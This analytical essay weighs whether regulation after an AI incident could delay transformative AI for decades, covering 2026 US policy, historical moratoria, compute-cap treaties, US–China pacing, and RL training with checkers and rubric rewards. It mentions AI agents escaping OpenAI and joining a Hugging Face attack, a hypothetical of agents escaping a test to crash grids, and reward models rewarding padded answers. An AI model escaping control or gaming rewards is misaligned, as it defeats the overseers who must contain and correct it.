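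Rodriguez compares two kinds of rule that would apply to every company. With safety checkpoints, a company whose model reached a dangerous level of capability would have to stop improving it until the company could show that the model was under control. The delay could be anywhere from almost nothing to several years. A speed limit would cap the compute used to train a model and raise the cap slowly. This could cause a lasting slowdown, though better algorithms would offset part of it.

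### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

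Coordinating the pace of AI development would cause more delay than admitting evaluators, but it is much harder to arrange. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Hawley, one of the Republicans most willing to regulate AI, firmly rejects exempting such companies from it.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Amodei, but President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies were free to slow down on their own. He opposed a government moratorium because he thought the United States would then lose its lead over China, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

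On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
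4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. It doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test models, so companies could meet it in very different ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

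Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027.

Some other developments began before the break-ins, though they look like responses to them. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state settled its final terms in the spring. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to stop training.

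After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. These could make a future agreement easier, but neither country has promised to slow AI development as part of them.

| Response | Delay so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pauses | At most about six weeks, at one company |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days, at one company |
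| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later release, with an unclear effect on research |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | None directly |
| White House accord | No required delay |
| New state laws | Some compliance work, but no required stop |
| Federal trade investigation | No known delay |
| US–China channel | None |

A weeks-long pause at one company may not delay transformative AI at all if a competitor would have reached it first.

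### Congress had bills but no coalition

Congress already had proposals to regulate AI. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a broader AI law.

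*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of that package passed a House committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The main safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing.

Two senators tried a faster route, unanimous consent, under which the Senate passes a bill without a vote unless somebody objects. On 16 September, John Kennedy tried it with a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul objected that the requirement might affect everything from search engines to medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the committee because he thought another study would delay action, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.

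On 29 September Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill in the same way, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Cruz was also negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks had stalled too.

The midterm elections added to the difficulty. Most members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the vote, and WYSO reports that Democrats seemed willing to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber. The parties also disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state ones. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Many Democrats and some Republicans opposed such limits on the states.

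Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

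Even with those majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60. Trump has opposed binding safety rules and remains president until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and demands for documents before any major law. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. In the same month, House members from both parties started an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate malfunctions and help write bills.

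But the bipartisan coalition behind the FRONTIER Act may be weakening. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also require more incident reports and would mandate disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. These changes may please Democrats but could drive away Republican senators whose votes the bill needs.

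The pending bills would cause very different delays:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would mostly add audits, safety plans and incident reports. In its current form, it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could cause a much longer delay than the paperwork.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Development could otherwise continue.
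- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act,** from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence.

The ban would probably cover AGI as well, because a summary quoted by MeriTalk defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. If the law lasted and other countries adopted similar bans, it could delay AGI by decades. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In the next Congress, it would still face the filibuster and a likely veto.

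Support for a pause has continued since the election. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari renewed their demands after Meta's chief AI officer warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI. Sanders also wants a national moratorium on new data centres. Voters have passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures could slow the growth of compute without addressing AI safety, although companies can often build elsewhere.

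**Chip export restrictions have a stronger coalition behind them.** In late October, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to Chinese buyers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres, and placed export restrictions on Megaspeed a week later. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

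Lawmakers had several draft bills ready, and both parties already agreed that China should not get the most advanced chips. The AI break-ins produced no comparable agreement. Export controls could delay Chinese developers but would do little to slow the American companies that lead the field, and many supporters of the controls want to keep that lead.

### A biological incident would be more visible but harder to attribute

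According to National Law Review, comprehensive AI legislation may not pass without a major incident. A biological attack that killed many people would create much more pressure for legislation than the break-ins did, but it would be much harder to prove that AI had contributed.

Investigators would have to establish several things:

1. The outbreak was deliberate, and not natural or the result of a laboratory accident.
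2. A particular person or group caused it.
3. They used an AI model while preparing it.
4. The model gave them help that they couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

Any of these steps could take years. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible. If an attacker ran a freely downloadable model on a private computer, no company would have a record of the conversation. Even a complete record might not show whether the attacker would have failed without the model.

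The best direct evidence on that last question comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). This randomised trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a set of tasks that together represented a complex laboratory procedure.

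About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five) succeeded. The difference was not significant, but with so few successes the trial could have detected only a large effect on this outcome. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have helped moderately, hindered slightly or made no difference.

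The trial also used models from mid-2025. Newer models are much more capable on many tests, and no comparable laboratory trial has measured how much they help novices. The trial is therefore not evidence that today's models are safe in this respect. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who may need help with different things.

Developers have become more cautious in their own assessments. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating some models as "High" in biological capability as a precaution. At that level, a model could meaningfully help novices cause severe harm. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the first such model met the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher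 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

These statements could matter politically after an attack, because legislators might not wait for proof that a model had helped if developers had already warned that one could. But during the investigation, a company could point to its safeguards and to the lack of evidence that the attacker had used its model. If the investigation took years, Congress would have to act on suspicion or risk letting the policy window close.

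## Would regulation after a severe incident last for decades?

Suppose an AI incident killed many people and Congress acted before the policy window closed. The new rules would delay transformative AI by decades only if five things were all true:

1. The incident is severe, and people blame AI for it.
2. The rules limit the development of AI, and not only its use.
3. They bind every country that could build frontier systems, the most capable AI of the day.
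4. They stay in force for decades.
5. Any AI progress that the rules fail to stop is slow.

Each of these could fail. People might blame a careless company or a foreign government instead of AI itself. Congress might pass security standards or liability rules, which would let companies keep training larger models. If only some countries stopped, the others could continue. Voters might want the rules lifted once the shock had faded and they could see what they were giving up. And developers could still make AI more capable under a limit on compute by improving its algorithms.

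Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, think a deadly enough incident would overcome some of the political obstacles. In Shapira's interview with the brothers, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie imagines 93 million people losing power for a month and two million of them dying. He expects that President Trump would then negotiate directly with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

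The two leaders might still agree on something much weaker than a stop. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that governments first decide at what point automated AI research becomes dangerous. If companies passed that point, governments would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty that would require audits and strict oversight above a certain amount of training compute. Either plan could slow development without ending it.

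### How long earlier restrictions lasted

Earlier restrictions on risky technologies lasted anywhere from seven months to more than 60 years.

| Restriction | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| No new reactor construction in the US | 1977–2013 | Existing reactors kept running, and other countries kept building |
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | From 1973; Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 | Concorde flew across the Atlantic until 2003 |
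| Voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Most other genetic research |
| US funding pause on some virus research | October 2014 to December 2017 | About half of the affected projects, through exceptions |
| US drug law after thalidomide | Since 1962 | Drug development, more slowly |
| Bans on reproductive cloning | Since the late 1990s in many countries | Animal cloning |

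The 36-year gap in American nuclear construction starts began in 1977, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. That was before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and before one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. So neither accident started the gap, although nuclear power seems to be the best example of accidents stopping a technology for decades.

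Orders had collapsed even earlier. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), a history written for the Energy Department, describes a "de facto national moratorium" on buying nuclear equipment by the time Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, finds that construction of new plants worldwide has been declining since 1975.

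Financial problems and weak demand explain much of this. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all American nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and they expected to sell less electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. That year the Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have been enough, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

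Safety rules also contributed, even without a disaster. Time reports that safety and environmental concerns increased the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve by the end of the decade.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, argues that Chernobyl had a large and permanent effect on nuclear power. It compares how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after 1986 in 34 countries. Growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year in democracies and by at most 0.3 elsewhere.

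The number of operating reactors is a poor measure of when utilities lost interest, though, because reactors open years after they are ordered. An American reactor ordered in 1973 that took twelve years to build would have opened in 1985. The American total would therefore have levelled off around the time of Chernobyl even without the accident.

The paper's evidence on lobbying does not have this problem. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions also began to speak against nuclear power more often. So the main effect of an accident may be to help a technology's opponents prolong a slump, rather than to start one.

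AI has no single competitor with as much to gain as coal had, but it has many opponents. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

**Supersonic flight** lost political support because of its noise, which everyone under the flight path would have heard, while few passengers would have gained from faster flights. In 1964 the US government tested public reaction by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and received thousands of complaints. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the ban on supersonic flight over land followed two years later. The ban lasted 52 years before Trump ordered its repeal.

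**Genetic and virus research** restarted much sooner. In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. By 1982, Americans could buy insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

The 2014 pause followed accidents in government laboratories. It stopped federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government lifted the pause after three years, once it had a process for reviewing such projects. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, so a restriction can return after it has been lifted.

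Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, led to a law that has lasted more than 60 years. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, although some of the decline began earlier.

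If a similar approval system cut AI progress to 40% of its present pace, a milestone ten years away would arrive 15 years late, and one a year away would arrive 18 months late. But the drug law controls sales and lets companies do laboratory research without proving anything first. An AI law based on it might slow the release of new models much more than the research behind them.

**Reproductive cloning** is the closest example of a technology being successfully stopped worldwide. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning human beings. The United States has no federal ban, but several states do. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, even though researchers in China had cloned monkeys by 2018.

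The stops that lasted for decades mostly involved technologies that few people badly wanted or that had good substitutes. Utilities could burn coal and gas, passengers could take slower planes, and infertile couples could use other treatments. Violations of the rules on reactors and supersonic flight were also easy to detect. The short stops covered research that scientists valued and expected to resume once they had agreed on precautions.

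AI is more like the research than like Concorde, because companies and governments want it badly and nothing else does the same work. A lasting stop would therefore need a stronger reason than any of these precedents had, such as a continuing fear that the next model could kill huge numbers of people. A law that slows AI but lets companies keep making money from it would probably be easier to maintain.

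### What a binding limit would require

A lasting stop would need limits on both compute and research, and a way for rival governments to check on each other. A voluntary agreement like the White House accord would not be enough.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has worked out in detail what decades-long regulation would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as one example of how governments could write such a ban. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023),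 borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The MIRI agreement sorts training runs by the total number of operations they use:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the agreement would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Both were released in 2025, and neither was the most capable model of its time. People could keep using models that already existed.

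To enforce the limit, governments would have to control AI chips:

1. Police and intelligence agencies find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers.
2. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them.
3. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, has to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000.
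4. Inspectors in these facilities check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

The 16-chip limit makes it slow to cheat with a small cluster. An H100 working at half its top speed performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the monitored level in about a week but need about two years to reach the banned one.

The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. Approved training runs could use only known methods, because a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

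**Verification is the main technical weakness.** Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Jeremie Harris says the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped doesn't exist yet. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up development of this technology now, so that it is ready if rival governments decide to make a deal.

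The agreement also leaves most chips in working order, so a government that decided to break it openly could quickly start training a large model. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but chose the milder version as a compromise that governments might accept. They rely on sanctions, and ultimately on other ways of disrupting the project, to deter violators.

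Governments might take years to negotiate an agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. The US Senate must then approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, which is why Jeremie Harris considers one a non-starter. Two presidents could make a deal faster without the Senate, but a later American president could abandon it more easily. An emergency deal is therefore more likely than a treaty, but less likely to last 20 years.

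Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as governments become more concerned.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October analysis for Forethought, that the United States has room to slow down, despite the usual argument against American regulation that China would take the lead. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies use for it, while people continue to use AI as widely as before.

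His argument rests on America having about nine times as much AI compute as China:

1. A lead of a few months in research is fragile, because China could copy American methods or steal a model. A lead in compute is much harder to take away.
2. More compute makes research faster. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.
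3. The United States could therefore use some of its compute for safety and security and still match China's research speed.
4. Even if both countries had equally good models, America could run about nine times as many copies of them.

Parrack adds that slowing down might not delay AI development much overall, since OpenAI has already lost weeks to pauses after its agents escaped. Companies could also use the time to protect their models from spies.

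One objection is that China could pool its compute in a single laboratory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time. By Parrack's numbers, four Chinese companies of equal size would together have slightly more compute than one leading American company. Pooling would then remove the American speed advantage unless American companies could pool their compute too. China might also get more chips if export controls failed.

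ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports Parrack's conclusion for a different reason, which is that Chinese companies have less to copy when American ones slow down. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods American companies have already tested, and buy training data after it gets cheaper. Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American progress.

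The estimate of how much China gains this way is uncertain because it depends partly on an assumption about how capability rises with compute, and because sources disagree about the size of the compute gap. According to ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, far more than Parrack's 3.5-fold gap between individual companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives a 16-fold gap, but between the two countries as a whole.

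These arguments support a modest slowdown much better than a long stop. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose the United States permanently banned frontier development and China carried on at 1/1.9 (about 53%) of the American pace. China would need about 13 months to make up a seven-month gap. If AGI had been one year away at the American pace, China would then need another 23 months to reach it, so AGI would arrive in about three years instead of one.

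If AGI had been 24 years away, as in the forecasts centred on 2050, the same ban would delay it by about 23 years. But China would have to remain slower for almost half a century, despite having decades to build its own chip industry. Other countries could also recruit American researchers. A ban in one country could therefore delay AGI by decades only if AGI was already far off and no other country caught up.

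China has reasons to refuse a joint stop. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is closing the gap with the United States in models and adding power plants much faster. A ceiling on development would preserve the American lead just as those advantages began to matter. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as fearmongering.

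American politicians may never feel safely ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If the implicit answer is always "larger", a bigger lead will not make a slowdown more likely.

A severe incident could change the American and Chinese governments' calculations, particularly if they feared losing control of AI more than losing the race. Scher and colleagues think that if America and China stopped AI development without enforcing a ban elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up with the present frontier in a couple of years. But they expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring nearly all others into the ban or suppress their AI projects.

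### How better algorithms would weaken a cap

A cap limits the compute in a training run, but developers can learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would erode as follows. The figures are arithmetic:

- **After 4.2 years,** algorithms are 100 times as efficient. A run of 10^24 operations, the most that the agreement allows, achieves what would take 10^26 today.
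- **After 6.3 years,** they are 1,000 times as efficient, and the same run achieves what would take 10^27. That is ten times the threshold at which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require government testing.
- **After 20 years,** they are about 3.5 billion times as efficient.

Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI requires, but a cap that weakens this much would be unlikely to prevent it for decades. Small clusters would also become dangerous. After two and a half years, one H100 could do what 16 could do at the start, so inspectors would have to monitor single chips.

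Cheaper hardware would make this harder still. If a dollar continued to buy 49% more performance each year, the performance that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $9,000 in 2035. A ban on making better chips could prevent this price drop, but the agreement mainly controls who has chips.

However, algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a cap. The threefold estimate comes from a period when developers had more compute for experiments each year, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Developers could still run many small experiments under the MIRI agreement, but Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for small models improved by only about 1.5-fold a year.

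| Yearly improvement | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 years | 3.5 billion-fold |
| 1.5× | 17 years | 3,300-fold |
| 1.2× | 38 years | 38-fold |

In the Whitfill model, progress would be even slower if ideas get harder to find. With β = 1 and a fixed amount of compute for experiments, algorithmic efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage. If it starts out growing at a rate of threefold a year, it rises only 23-fold in 20 years, and a 1,000-fold gain would take about 900 years.

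That is too pessimistic if researchers can get help from AI. The agreement lets people keep using existing models, and coding agents could help a small illegal team do the work of a large one. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If efficiency triples each year, that one change equals almost two years of progress.

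A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the beginning, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They would also let governments lower the cap over time. A compute cap could last for decades, but only if governments kept tightening it and could stop most of the research that would make it useless. Each tightening would give countries and companies another chance to object.

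### Two hypothetical incidents

The kind of incident matters as much as its size. In one invented case, an engineered virus kills 300,000 people in several countries. Police catch the man who made it within weeks, and his saved conversations show that an AI model solved problems he had repeatedly failed to solve. In a second invented case, payment systems and power grids fail in a dozen countries for ten days, costing $400 billion but killing few people. American officials suspect that a company's AI agents escaped from a test. The company blames hackers working for a foreign government, which denies it.

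People would blame AI for the outbreak, at least in part. The evidence in this case is much clearer than investigators could normally expect. After the outage, however, experts could disagree for years about the cause, which would give politicians who opposed regulation a respectable reason to wait.

Even a clear cause would not necessarily lead to limits on development. After the outbreak, Congress could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, or ban the free release of models with dangerous biological knowledge. Either measure would address the attack more directly than a cap on all training. A cap would become more likely if investigators found that the company's safeguards had failed despite proper testing, because legislators would then have less reason to trust the next model's safeguards. The outage would more likely lead to rules on testing, network security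 and liability.

The two incidents differ most in their effect on other countries. Every government has reason to fear an epidemic that could cross its borders, and would lose little by sharing evidence about the attacker. A cyberattack of uncertain origin could make governments distrust each other. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* warns that governments might misattribute an AI-enabled attack and let it escalate into a geopolitical crisis. A government that thought a rival had attacked it would want better AI for its cyber defence, and would be less willing to let that rival's inspectors into its data centres.

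Rules made after the outbreak would probably also last longer than rules made after the outage. Families of the dead might campaign for decades to keep them, and repealing them would look reckless. But if the rules dealt only with biological risks, they could stay in force forever without delaying transformative AI much. After the outage, companies would repair their systems within weeks or months, and each year without another failure would weaken the case for strict rules.

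AI could still progress in areas the rules didn't cover. A company that had to remove dangerous biology from its models could still train larger ones to write software and do AI research, the skills that matter most for automating AI development. For the outbreak to delay transformative AI by decades, governments would have to conclude that no model more capable than existing ones could be made safe, even one that knew no biology.

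## Tasks that cannot be checked, and what model collapse means

Transformative AI could be decades away, even if investors kept investing and governments imposed no new limits, if developers had no good way to train models for work such as strategy and research planning. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. "Model collapse" properly refers to damage from training models on model-generated data, though people sometimes use the term for a possible failure on tasks that a computer cannot check.

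### Training with a checker

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. With verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides which answers are better. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With a checker, it works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
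2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program calculates each answer's "advantage", which shows how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable.

The advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

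where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward, mean(*r*) is the average reward in the group, and std(*r*) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and is right once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
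| 428 | 0 | −0.58 |

The rarer a correct answer is, the more strongly training reinforces it. If two of the four answers were right, each correct one would have an advantage of only +1. If all four were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method therefore needs tasks that the model can already complete sometimes.

GRPO also limits how much a single training step can change the model, and subtracts a penalty if the model drifts far from an earlier version. Every part of an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct result reached through faulty reasoning is rewarded as much as a sound derivation. A survey of scoring methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes attempts to fix this by adding criteria that penalise bad reasoning steps.

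DeepSeek originally scored answers with a learned reward model instead of a checker. GRPO raised its model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The version of GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 appears in later work such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

### Checkability is a matter of degree

A non-verifiable domain is a kind of work for which there is no cheap, reliable and automatic way to check quality. Most work can be partly checked, and the checks differ in how much they cost, how long they take and what they miss.

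| Work | Best check | Cost and waiting time | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof-checking program, if the proof is in a formal language | Usually seconds or minutes, and very cheap | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Software feature | Automated tests | Minutes, once somebody has written the tests | Whether the code is easy to maintain and users want the feature |
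| Business strategy | The company's later profits | Years, and much of the company's money | Whether another strategy would have done better |
| Research agenda | The discoveries it leads to | Often decades, and many people's careers | Whether the same effort would have achieved more elsewhere |

Waiting time matters because training requires many checks. DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass would produce about 9.2 million answers to score. If each check took one second, a thousand processors could finish in under three hours. But a business strategy might take three years to show results, and a company can't try 64 strategies from the same starting point. Its profits also depend on luck, competitors and the economy.

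Research agendas can take even longer to judge. If neural-network research from 1989 had been rewarded only after the 2012 breakthrough, the reward would have come 23 years later.

Developers can make parts of such work checkable. A program could confirm that a strategy's budget adds up, or score its sales forecast after three months. AI research is easier to check than many other sciences because a small experiment can show within a day whether a new training method lowers a model's error. But a strategy with a correct budget and an accurate short-term forecast can still ruin the company, and a research agenda can yield a series of successful small experiments without producing an important result.

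### Substitutes for a checker

When no checker exists, developers can use another model to estimate quality, such as a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial patterns, such as a preference for long answers or certain formatting. A model trained with these scores may therefore learn to write longer answers instead of better ones.

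Developers can also ask a capable language model to score each answer, for instance from 1 to 10. This doesn't require people to compare answers, but it leaves the criteria to the model, which can also miss mistakes that an expert would notice.

A rubric gives the judge more guidance. It lists criteria for a good answer to a particular question and gives each one a weight. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Here is an invented rubric for a question about a sprained ankle, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for essential, important and optional criteria and for avoiding pitfalls:

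| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says when to get an X-ray | 1.0 | Yes |
| Says how long to rest | 0.7 | No |
| Suggests ice | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids dangerous advice | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer meets criteria worth 2.2 out of 2.9, so its reward is 0.76. Adding a sentence about rest would raise the reward to 1. The rubric has no criterion for relevance, so the answer could also include ten paragraphs on the history of bandages without lowering its reward.

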